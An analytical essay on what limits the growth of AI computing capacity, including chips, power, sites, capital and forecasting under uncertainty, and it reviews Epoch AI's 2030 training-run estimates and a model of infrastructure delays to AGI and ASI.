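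The default rates also measure different things. Chip production is the total computing power made in a year, while memory bandwidth is an improvement per GPU, so total bandwidth grows faster than 28 percent if the number of GPUs is rising. Energy is measured in units of power, and newer chips do more computing per megawatt. If hardware efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, as Epoch AI estimates, 15 percent more power allows about 61 percent more compute (1.15 × 1.40 = 1.61). The power limit would then grow faster than the chip limit, and chips would remain the binding limit indefinitely.

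The 45 percent also looks too low. Stanford credits it to Epoch AI's data on chip sales, but Epoch AI itself estimates that the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold (150 percent) a year. With that rate for chips and 61 percent for power, the crossing in the example comes after about 19 months. The same starting point can therefore lead to a crossing in 19 months, in three years or never, depending on the growth rates used and whether they are in the same units.

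### Why the gaps close and reopen

Companies have good reason to even out their limits. When chips are the binding limit, another substation adds no effective compute, so a company that expects this to last will spend its next dollar on chips. When power is the limit, the company will try to delay its chip orders and look for turbines. With perfect foresight and identical lead times, all the limits would rise together and no capacity would sit idle.

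Companies have to commit to some inputs years before others, so the input with the longest lead time becomes the limit when demand exceeds the early forecast and is left with slack when demand falls short. Suppose a company forecast in 2022 that it would need 100 units of compute in 2026, and applied for a grid connection that took four years. In 2025 it raised its forecast to 200 and ordered chips that took one year. In 2026 it would have chips for 200 units but power for only 100. If it had instead cut its forecast to 60 in 2025, it would have ordered fewer chips and had 40 units of power to spare.

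Forecasts of American data-centre capacity have risen sharply. In 2025 CSIS cited SemiAnalysis data showing more than 80 GW in development that could open by 2030. SemiAnalysis now expects developers to add about that much in 2030 alone, and its current forecast implies roughly 236 GW of additions from 2026 to 2030. The two figures aren't quite comparable, but a utility that planned its power plants around the first would have far too little capacity for the second.

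Lead times can also lengthen. CSIS found turbine makers quoting deliveries past 2028. In late summer 2026, On Energy gave 2031 for a new order of a large GE Vernova turbine, so the delivery date had moved back by more than the time between the two reports.

Capacity also arrives in steps, which can make the binding limit switch back and forth. A hypothetical campus starts with chips for 60 units and adds chips for 50 more each year. Its power supply supports 100 units until a second substation opens in year 2 and raises that to 200. Chips bind at the start, power binds in year 1, and chips bind again in year 2. By year 3 the campus has chips for 210 units, so power binds again.

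A company can choose which input to have too much of. On Microsoft's July earnings call, finance chief Amy Hood said that about two-thirds of the company's capital spending that quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, which have relatively short lead times (Microsoft, 2026). If demand weakens, she said, Microsoft can slow those purchases and change the timing of much of its construction. The share spent on short-lived assets rose to about three-quarters in the following quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026).

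If a finished site's costs split the same way, an empty building ties up a quarter of the money and its chips in storage tie up three-quarters. Chips also go out of date faster, so it is cheaper to build first and buy them last. But this works only if chips are available at short notice, and memory makers have already promised much of their output for years ahead. A buyer that fears losing its place in the queue may accept racks before it has anywhere to put them, as Amazon did.

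### The record from 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, blamed the shortage of AI chips on the company's limited capacity for advanced packaging. He said TSMC could meet about 80 percent of its customers' needs and expected the problem to ease in about a year and a half. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity quickly, but demand grew too, and packaging was still in short supply in 2025.

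By 2024 the evidence on the binding limit in the United States was already mixed. Chip packaging and memory were still scarce, but the internal Amazon document from that year listed power, permits, water and labour, and not chips, as the company's obstacles in the Americas.

In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he had chips in inventory that he couldn't plug in because he lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings ready to take servers and close to power. He called power the biggest issue, but described it as the difficulty of finishing buildings fast enough near a supply. His remark therefore covers construction and the grid connection as well as electricity, although TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* presents it as a shortage of energy. The remark doesn't show which of the three was last to be ready.

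A few days earlier, Microsoft had told investors that its cloud would stay short of capacity until at least June 2026 (Foley, 2025, *Microsoft Q1 FY'26 earnings*). After June, Hood said that demand still exceeded supply "in a relatively extreme moment".

Evidence from 2026 points to both chips and power as limits. Memory prices rose steeply, and in July TSMC's chief executive said that tight packaging supply was limiting his customers' growth. In August Amazon was putting finished racks into warehouses because some of its sites had no power for them. By October, research firms at an industry forum listed power, construction speed, immature technology and funding as hurdles alongside chips (Liu, 2026, *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles*).

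These accounts are compatible because a memory shortage limits the number of chips in the world, while a delayed substation leaves some of those chips idle.

### What the largest buyers said in October 2026

All four of the largest cloud and internet companies reported results between 21 and 29 October.

Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital projects in the quarter, after telling investors to expect more than $50 billion. The company attributed the difference to late delivery of some cloud capacity that it rents from other firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off* (2026). Microsoft had the money and the customers, and sales at Azure, its cloud business, still grew by 48 percent. The late delivery fits the delays in construction and commissioning at rented sites, though late chips would have had the same effect.

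Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers are "gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). That is about 2.25 million chips a year. This rate is consistent with the racks in warehouses, since a company can install chips quickly at sites with power while other sites lack it.

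Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent company, said customers had used the new Gemini 4 Argon model far more heavily than Gemini 3 despite limited capacity (The Free Press Journal, *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*). Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, expects renting cloud capacity from other companies to reduce profit margins in the near term (CNA, *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*, 2026). Google makes its own AI chips and sells some of them, so the fact that it also rents capacity suggests that it needs finished, powered capacity sooner than it can build it.

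Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that adding users to Meta's AI agent, Muse, would require significant investment because it needs so much computing. Freedom Bunker's *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026), a repost of a market commentary, also quotes her as expecting Meta's compute cost efficiency to improve more than tenfold within a year. If most of that gain comes from better software, Meta could serve many more people without increasing its physical effective compute.

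These statements are good evidence that buyers want more compute than they can get, but weak evidence of which input is short, because a shortage of any one would produce the same complaint. Executives also have a reason to stress strong demand when investors are worried about spending.

### Signs of a binding limit

Since "demand exceeds supply" doesn't identify the scarce input, an observer needs signs that would look different under different shortages.

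| Sign | If chips bind | If power or sites bind | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle stock | Powered halls wait for racks | Racks wait in warehouses | Racks in Amazon's warehouses |
| Input prices | Memory and chips get dearer | Turbines and connected sites get dearer | Both |
| Old chips | Owners keep them | Owners replace them early to free up power | Owners keep them |
| Land | Connected sites carry a small premium | Connected sites carry a large premium | Large premium |

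Ian Nieboer concluded in On Energy in late summer that chips were still the binding limit. Borrowing an argument from Goldratt's factory novel *The Goal*, he wrote that if power were the constraint, GPUs should be stranded in warehouses, and he had not seen any. Amazon's emails and Nadella's remark, however, both describe such a stock.

Idle racks don't rule out a chip shortage, however. When chips are hard to get, companies take delivery early and hold them in case they can't get more later. A better test would be whether owners of idle racks offer them for sale. If they sold at a discount, chips would be plentiful relative to powered sites. Amazon seems to be keeping its racks close to where it will need them, which suggests it expects replacements to be hard to find.

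The continued use of old chips is the strongest evidence for a chip shortage. On Energy reports that owners are renewing rental contracts for older GPUs at rates above the original ones. A shortage of any input could raise these rates, because customers rent the GPU together with its power, cooling and building. But an owner with spare new chips and no spare power would gain by replacing its H100s, so owners who keep them in service either can't get enough new chips or can't install them. Many older halls can't install them because their air cooling can't handle the new racks, so the evidence favours a chip shortage but doesn't prove it.

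Prices have risen for both chips and power plants. In July, Amazon raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion, and Jassy said the main reason was more expensive memory chips, according to Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*. On Energy expects large gas turbine plants to cost $2.4 million per megawatt by 2027, up from $0.9 million in 2023.

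In On Energy's figures, an acre of raw land costs $75,000 and an acre with a live grid connection costs $1.67 million, or 22 times as much. Only 5 percent of the parcels that enter the approval process get a connection. If the others kept their raw value, the average acre would be worth 0.05 × $1.67 million + 0.95 × $75,000, or about $155,000. A developer who starts with raw land can therefore expect to double its money on average, before accounting for studies, equipment and years of waiting. Much of the premium compensates developers for the risk of failure, which reflects how hard it is to get permits and a grid connection. Raw land is plentiful. The largest cloud companies control about 54,000 buildable acres and have developed less than 40 percent of them.

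Nieboer argues that small generators can supply more power than new data centres need. He estimates that makers of fuel cells, engines and small turbines derived from jet engines can produce about 25 GW of equipment a year, against data-centre additions of about 7.5 GW. SynMax's satellite data suggest that American additions will be 14 to 16 GW in 2026, about twice that figure. An isolated site also needs spare machines, so 25 GW of equipment could serve only 15 to 19 GW of load. Data centres in other countries want the same equipment, which leaves little or no surplus.

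One of his arguments for a chip shortage was also out of date, since he cited packaging capacity that was booked through mid-2026. TSMC's July statement supports the same point better.

Loosening a limit shows most directly whether it was binding. Microsoft cut the time between a GPU's arrival and its first use by nearly half over a year in its largest regions, and its CFO, Amy Hood, said customers quickly bought the extra capacity. Microsoft already had the chips and power during the weeks it saved, so installation had been the binding limit. A company that adds 1 GW a quarter and saves four weeks on each delivery has about 0.3 GW more running at any time, but it doesn't grow any faster after that one-time gain.

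Chips and powered sites appear to be almost equally limiting in the United States. Owners are keeping old chips because chips are scarce, while some new chips are waiting for sites with power. TSMC helps keep the two limits close by checking customers' buildings before it commits chips to them. With the limits this close, a large increase in one input alone adds little effective compute, because the other becomes the limit almost immediately. Nieboer expects the chip shortage to ease as factories expand, while power and suitable buildings get harder to deliver, so he forecasts that power and construction will become the binding limit.

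### Is capital a seventh limit?

The buildout now uses more cash than some of the largest companies generate. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capital spending.

| Company | Period | Free cash flow ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | July–September 2026 | +18.6 |
| Meta | July–September 2026 | −2.1 |
| Alphabet | July–September 2026 | −9.1 |
| Amazon | 12 months to September 2026 | −42.4 |

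The Amazon and Meta figures come from their results announcements (Amazon, 2026; Meta, 2026), and the other two come from *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026). Alphabet's outflow includes a one-off $5.2 billion payment for a European fine. Without it, the outflow would have been about $3.9 billion.

A company with negative cash flow can still have large reserves. Alphabet held $265.1 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, after raising $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares during the quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Those reserves would last more than seven years at the latest rate of outflow, but less than two if capital spending rose by half and nothing else changed. Ashkenazi expects capital spending to increase significantly in 2027, and Rijo (2026),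 in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found $1.08 trillion of commitments in Alphabet's filing, some extending past 2031.

Meta has less room, with $82.45 billion held in September, and has created a new class of non-voting shares. It said in a filing that it may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026). Investors have begun to object. Meta's shares fell about 7 percent after its results, and Alphabet's fell more than 10 percent. Nadella told analysts in July that "all of us" were reading a book about 1873, when a collapse in railway finance led to a long depression.

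Money affects new capacity differently from the way it affects chips already running. If lenders stopped paying for data centres tomorrow, existing sites would keep operating as long as their revenue covered electricity, staff and repairs. Capital therefore doesn't belong in the minimum for compute that can run today. It belongs in the calculation of what companies add:

new capacity = min(what suppliers and builders can deliver, B / c),

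where B is the budget and c is the cost of each unit of finished capacity. Suppose a company has $200 billion and a gigawatt costs $40 billion, a round number for illustration. It can afford 5 GW. If suppliers can deliver only 4, extra money adds nothing. If they can deliver 6, the budget binds.

A physical shortage can also raise c, which makes money the binding limit sooner. If higher memory prices added 10 percent to the cost, the same $200 billion would buy about 4.5 GW. Part of Amazon's extra $20 billion in 2026 pays for higher prices instead of more machines, so compute grows less than capital spending does.

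By this test, capital was not binding for the largest companies in late 2026. Microsoft spent less than it had planned because capacity arrived late, and Jassy said in July that even $220 billion would leave some demand unmet. The automated model in which capital binds until 2036 is hard to reconcile with either fact. Capital is more likely to limit smaller developers, since they have to borrow before they can pay deposits on chips and generators. A fall in investor confidence in 2027 would mostly affect capacity due to open in 2028 or later, because developers have already ordered much of what will open before then.

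### The United States, China and Northern Virginia

The binding limit differs between places because only some inputs can be moved, and because governments decide who may buy those.

The United States has received about 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022. The chips that arrive each year need more power than the country's grids add, so on-site generation and sites finished earlier have to cover the difference. American companies can buy almost any chip on the market, so the country is among the first places where power and construction limit compute as much as chip supply does.

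If China's share of about 10 percent applies to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, it has received about 2 million, which would need roughly 3 GW of power. A single American campus, Meta's Hyperion, is due to have a 7 GW supply. Even if Chinese chips needed twice as much power for the same work, a country of China's size could easily supply the 6 GW required.

Chips are therefore almost certainly the tighter limit in China. American export controls restrict what Chinese companies can buy, and Huawei, their main domestic supplier, made only about 6 percent of the world's AI chips in 2025. A single legal decision can make a large difference. At the end of that year, Nvidia had roughly 700,000 H200s in stock, probably for Chinese customers. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so delivering all of them would have raised China's stock of AI compute by about a third.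 TechRadar mentions analysts who see China's lead in hydropower and nuclear energy as an advantage in AI. Extra power stations add nothing to Chinese compute while chips are the limit, but they would let China expand quickly if it could get more chips.

In Northern Virginia, by contrast, the limit is power rather than chips. Companies in the region, the world's largest data-centre market, can order the same chips as anyone else in the United States, but some sites wait up to seven years for power. Developers keep building there because of its fibre-optic networks and short response times for users, according to CSIS, which expected the region to host 20 GW or more by 2030.

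CSIS also reports that the local utility, Dominion Energy, planned in 2024 to build 12 GW of solar, 6 GW of gas, 6 GW of offshore wind and 4.5 GW of storage by 2039. Under PJM's reliability ratings, the gas and solar would provide about 6.2 GW of firm capacity. Counting the wind and storage at their full rated output, which is far too generous, brings the total to only 16.7 GW, nine years after the data centres were due. Part of the 20 GW is already running, and Dominion can import power from the rest of PJM's grid. But imports need transmission lines, so they move some of the constraint from generation to the grid connection.

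A regional shortage of power reduces the world's compute only if the chips can't be used elsewhere. Training can run far from users, and CSIS found that developers of training sites were already moving to places with faster access to power, such as Louisiana and Mississippi. If a chip meant for Virginia starts running in Mississippi without delay, total compute is unchanged. Services that need Virginia's short response times can't move as easily, so the region can stay short of compute even while the national total grows.

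## Forecasting with a minimum when every limit is uncertain

A forecaster has to estimate every limit, and each estimate may turn out too high or too low. Taking the best estimate of each limit and picking the lowest usually overstates effective compute, even when the individual estimates have no bias.

### Why uncertainty lowers the expected minimum

Suppose a site's power will allow either 80 or 120 units of compute, with equal probability, and so will its chips. Each limit averages 100. If the two are independent, the site gets 120 units only when both turn out high, which happens a quarter of the time. The expected minimum is

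0.25 × 120 + 0.75 × 80 = 90.

With six such limits, all of them turn out high only once in 64 cases, and the expected minimum falls to 80.6.

The general rule, with E for the expected (average) value, is

E[min(X₁, …, Xₙ)] ≤ min(E[X₁], …, E[Xₙ]).

The minimum is never larger than any single limit, so its average can't be larger than the lowest of the limits' averages. The two are equal only if the limit with the lowest average is also the lowest, or tied for lowest, in every possible outcome. If the site's chips allowed 130 or 170 units instead, they would never bind, and the expected minimum would be 100. Uncertainty therefore matters most when the limits are close together, as chips and powered sites seem to be in the United States.

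The shortfall remains when many sites are added together. A hundred independent sites with six such limits each would run about 8,060 units in total, not 10,000. Random differences between sites average out, which makes the total easier to predict, but the expected total is still the lower figure.

When the amounts are uncertain, a small increase in any limit that could turn out to be the lowest raises compute on average, whereas if every amount is known, loosening a limit with slack adds nothing. If power has a 70 percent chance of being the lowest limit and chips have a 30 percent chance, one more unit of power adds 0.7 units of compute on average, and one more unit of chips adds 0.3.

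Alternatives have the opposite effect. A site that can use the larger of two independent power supplies, each equally likely to be 80 or 120, gets 120 three-quarters of the time and averages 110.

### Limits that move together

If power and chips always turn out high or low together, the expected minimum is 100, the same as for either limit alone. For two limits that can each be 80 or 120,

expected minimum = 90 + 10ρ,

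where ρ is their correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The table also shows six limits, assuming that a common cause decides all of them with probability ρ and that they are otherwise independent.

| Correlation | Two limits | Six limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 80.6 |
| 0.25 | 92.5 | 85.5 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 90.3 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

An investment boom pays for both chip factories and power plants, so it raises the chip and electricity limits together. Competition for the same resources can push limits in opposite directions, since electricians building a substation can't also wire the data hall. At a correlation of −1, one of the two limits is always low, so the site always gets 80.

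The same reasoning applies to dates. If six independent steps each have an 80 percent chance of finishing on time, the chance that all six do is 0.8⁶, or 26 percent. For the whole project to have an 80 percent chance, each step would need a chance of about 96 percent. If a single common cause determines whether all six steps finish on time, the project's chance is the same as each step's, 80 percent. Delay statistics alone can't show whether steps fail independently or together. The 26 percent of capacity that slipped in 2025 could reflect six independent steps that are each 95 percent reliable, or less reliable steps that tend to fail together.

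### Epoch AI's 2024 study

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that a company could carry out by 2030 as the minimum of four limits. It gave each limit an 80 percent range, meaning it saw an 80 percent chance that the true value fell inside.

| Limit | Largest training run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
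| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

The data limit depends on how much text, image and video data exists to train on. A common rule is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, which turns the training formula C = 6ND into C = 0.3D². The study estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a run of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Because D is squared, a tenfold error in the data estimate causes a hundredfold error in the size of the run, which helps explain why this range is the widest.

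Latency is the delay in passing results between chips. A model learns in steps, and each step has to wait for the update from the one before. Suppose a company trains across data centres on an 11,000 km loop of optical fibre. Signals need at least 110 milliseconds to make the two round trips that each update requires, so the company can fit about 240 million updates into 300 days. At 60 million tokens per update, the model could learn from 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens, which corresponds to a limit of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP that more chips wouldn't raise.

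The study's model also includes a choice between training at one campus and training across several:

run = min(max(campus, min(distributed power, bandwidth)), chips, data, latency).

Epoch AI simulated the uncertain inputs together and correlated some of them. It set a correlation of 0.5 between the growth of data-centre power and the growth of GPU production, reasoning that investors who pay for more GPUs will also pay for more power.

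Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would likely be feasible by 2030. It expected power to be the first constraint and chips the second.

That figure is the midpoint of the power range on a logarithmic scale. If it is also the median, there is only an even chance that power would allow a run of that size, and the other three limits would have to allow it too. Treating each range as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that all four allow it is roughly one in three if the limits are independent and one in two if they are perfectly correlated. With independent limits, the largest run with an even chance of being possible is about 10²⁹ FLOP, half the headline figure. "Likely" therefore seems too strong for the published ranges, although Epoch AI chose its power estimates to be conservative.

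To convert the run into electricity, Epoch AI started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other overheads, those GPUs needed 27 MW. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected three changes to reduce the power it needed:

- chips four times as energy-efficient
- a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the work done per watt
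- runs lasting three times as long

Together these cut the power by a factor of 24, and 27 MW × 5,000 / 24 is about 5.6 GW, which the study rounds to 6 GW. The last item spreads the same energy over more days rather than making the hardware more efficient, so a company that wanted the model in a third of the time would need about 17 GW.

### How the assumptions have held up

The study projected that GPU production would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year and each chip's speed by 44 percent a year. Together, these rates would multiply computing power by 1.9 to 2.9 each year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the actual increase since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year, within that range.

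Data-centre power capacity has grown faster than the study assumed. Its central estimate had American data centres growing from 40 GW in 2024 to 90 GW in 2030, with about 30 GW of that for AI. By November 2026, Cleanview counted 65 GW in operation and 58 GW under construction. The total of 123 GW is well above the study's estimate for 2030, though the two sources may define capacity differently.

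Chip efficiency has also improved faster than expected. The study assumed 28 percent a year, and Epoch AI now estimates roughly 40 percent. Over six years, the higher rate multiplies efficiency by 7.5 instead of 4.4. The 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run would then need about 3 GW instead of 6, unless the newer estimate already includes the gain from 8-bit arithmetic.

A single site may come close to the 2030 figure before 2030. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. That is 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a month in 16-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit, at twice the speed, the site would perform about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months if one huge run could use it as efficiently as many small ones.

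The assumptions about how companies would use their chips have been less accurate. The study's best guess was that the company with the most AI compute would hold 33 percent of the total and could devote 80 percent of its share to one training run. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, although the leading developers' share is growing.

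The 80 percent figure looks less accurate. A run that used 80 percent of a company's compute for two to nine months would use 13 to 60 percent of its compute for the year. According to Epoch AI, final training runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and most of the rest went to experiments. The research and development total excludes compute used to serve users.

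Training runs have also grown less than the trend predicted. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Companies disclose little, so larger runs may exist. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 would take a 400-fold increase over Grok 4, or about 4.5-fold a year for four years.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains part of the slowdown. OpenAI had found that it gained more from post-training, which refines a model, than from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of data. It applied post-training to a smaller model because scaling up post-training would have taken more time and experiments. Epoch AI expected training compute to start growing again once developers had scaled up post-training.

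OpenAI's published figures on how well its models predict text, which mainly reflect pretraining, are some evidence of a change. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. Better algorithms could have caused much of that improvement, so it doesn't show how much more compute OpenAI used.

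### The International AI Safety Report

The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), cites forecasts suggesting that the largest training runs could grow 125-fold by 2030 without meeting hard limits in energy, chips or data. It also gives a figure of roughly 3,000-fold by then if the recent growth of about fivefold a year continued.

Starting from Grok 4, a 125-fold increase gives about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP and a 3,000-fold increase gives 1.5 × 10³⁰. Epoch AI's 2024 figure lies between them. Bengio and colleagues also describe growth at current rates as technically feasible until about 2030, which is hard to reconcile with the lower number. Chips don't explain the difference, because according to the same report, chip production could support a run 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's, or 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

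Bengio and colleagues expect the largest runs in 2030 to need 4 to 16 GW of power. They think American construction can probably support runs of around 10 GW, and conclude that energy is unlikely to stop growth this decade. That conclusion holds for the lower part of their range but not the top, which is well above 10 GW. A company could also divide a run among several sites. In October 2025 Epoch AI sketched a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expected developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first.

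Any projection to 2030 depends heavily on the growth rate it assumes. *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that the computing power of the largest site grows 3.3-fold a year, but simulations of the errors in its data gave rates from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. Over four years, the low rate gives 28-fold growth, the central rate 119-fold and the high rate 677-fold.

### One training run and total compute

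A company's total compute can grow quickly while its largest training run does not. OpenAI's fleet grew from 0.2 to 1.9 GW between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), yet GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5.

A possible training run can be much larger than an actual one. At 40 percent of its peak 8-bit speed, an H100 performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in six months. Roughly 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. By the 2024 study's rule, one company could have devoted 26 percent of them (80 percent of 33 percent) to a single run. In six months, those chips would have performed about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times as many as Grok 4's run. No company did this, because the chips were spread over many sites and owners, and most were running experiments or serving users.

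Data and latency limit training runs, but neither belongs in the minimum for effective compute because they don't stop chips from working. For example, a company that runs out of useful training data can still use its GPUs to serve customers or run experiments.

The 2024 study didn't separately model some limits on effective compute, such as grid connections, transformers and permits. Epoch AI relied on utilities' and analysts' forecasts of data-centre growth, which already allow for some of the delays these cause.

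### Physical headroom and advanced AI

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, an August 2026 paper by Mikhail Burtsev, models how AI progress might speed up as AI systems help to build their successors. One part of it adds a physical limit. Software progress determines what capability is possible, but developers can deploy it only if

compute required ≤ compute that the infrastructure supports.

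Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at two points on a scale of research capability. He defines headroom, F, as available compute divided by the compute AGI requires, measured when the software first reaches AGI. He assumes that ASI needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and that available compute grows about 28 percent a year (a continuous rate of 0.25).

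In the scenario he uses, software takes 11.8 years to get from AGI to ASI. The infrastructure can support ASI after ln(100/F) / 0.25 years, where F is the headroom, and ASI arrives on the later of the two dates. If F is 2, the infrastructure takes 15.6 years, which delays ASI by 3.8 years.

| Headroom when software reaches AGI | Delay to AGI | Delay to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none |
| 2 | none | 3.8 years |
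| 0.75 | 1.2 years | 7.7 years |

A headroom of about 5.2 would be just enough to avoid any delay to ASI.

The delays depend mostly on how fast available compute is assumed to grow. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI computing power have since 2024, a headroom of 0.75 would delay AGI by about four months and ASI not at all. The delays also depend on how fast software improves. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, software goes from AGI to ASI in less than six months. In that scenario, a headroom of 2 would delay ASI by about 15 years at his growth rate, and by nearly 4 years if compute grew 2.5-fold a year.

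These runs show how a physical limit can have no effect on slow software progress and a large effect on fast progress. They can't show when either threshold will arrive or how likely a delay is, because Burtsev chose the headroom, the 100-fold requirement and the growth rate for illustration. The runs also leave out the physical limit's effect on research. Developers short of compute would run fewer experiments, which could slow software progress too.

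### Better algorithms don't raise a limit

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given result, but it leaves a site's chips, power and permits as they were. Bengio and colleagues put the gain at two- to sixfold a year. Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, which would occupy about 8,000 H100s for six months. After four years of progress, an equally good model would need the following:

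| Yearly gain in efficiency | H100s needed after four years |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 500 |
| 3-fold | 100 |
| 6-fold | 6 |

This one rate is therefore as uncertain as many of the physical limits. Bengio and colleagues also write that progress at the upper end would cut the compute needed by a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030, but at sixfold a year the reduction would pass a factor of 100 in less than three years.

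Gains can also come suddenly. Epoch AI estimates that the post-training methods introduced around September 2024 let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain instead costs $20 million, plus $2 million for post-training.

Recent models suggest that leading performance doesn't always require a record-sized training run. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, cites Anthropic's statement that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's total. A reply notes that this covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more. backslashN worries that international agreements based on monitoring large clusters would miss capable models trained on smaller ones.

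Cheaper training hasn't reduced demand for chips and power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Companies use the savings to train better models, run more experiments and serve more users, so a forecast of physical effective compute shouldn't assume that better algorithms will leave chips idle.

A forecast of AI capability needs both quantities and must count each gain only once. Burtsev's compute requirement already accounts for algorithmic progress, so lowering it again for better algorithms would count that progress twice.

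Compute and algorithmic efficiency can partly make up for each other over time. If a power shortage halves a company's compute, and every eight months better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a given model, the company can train the model it had planned about eight months late. Its competitors benefit from better algorithms too, so the company remains behind any rival that has enough power.
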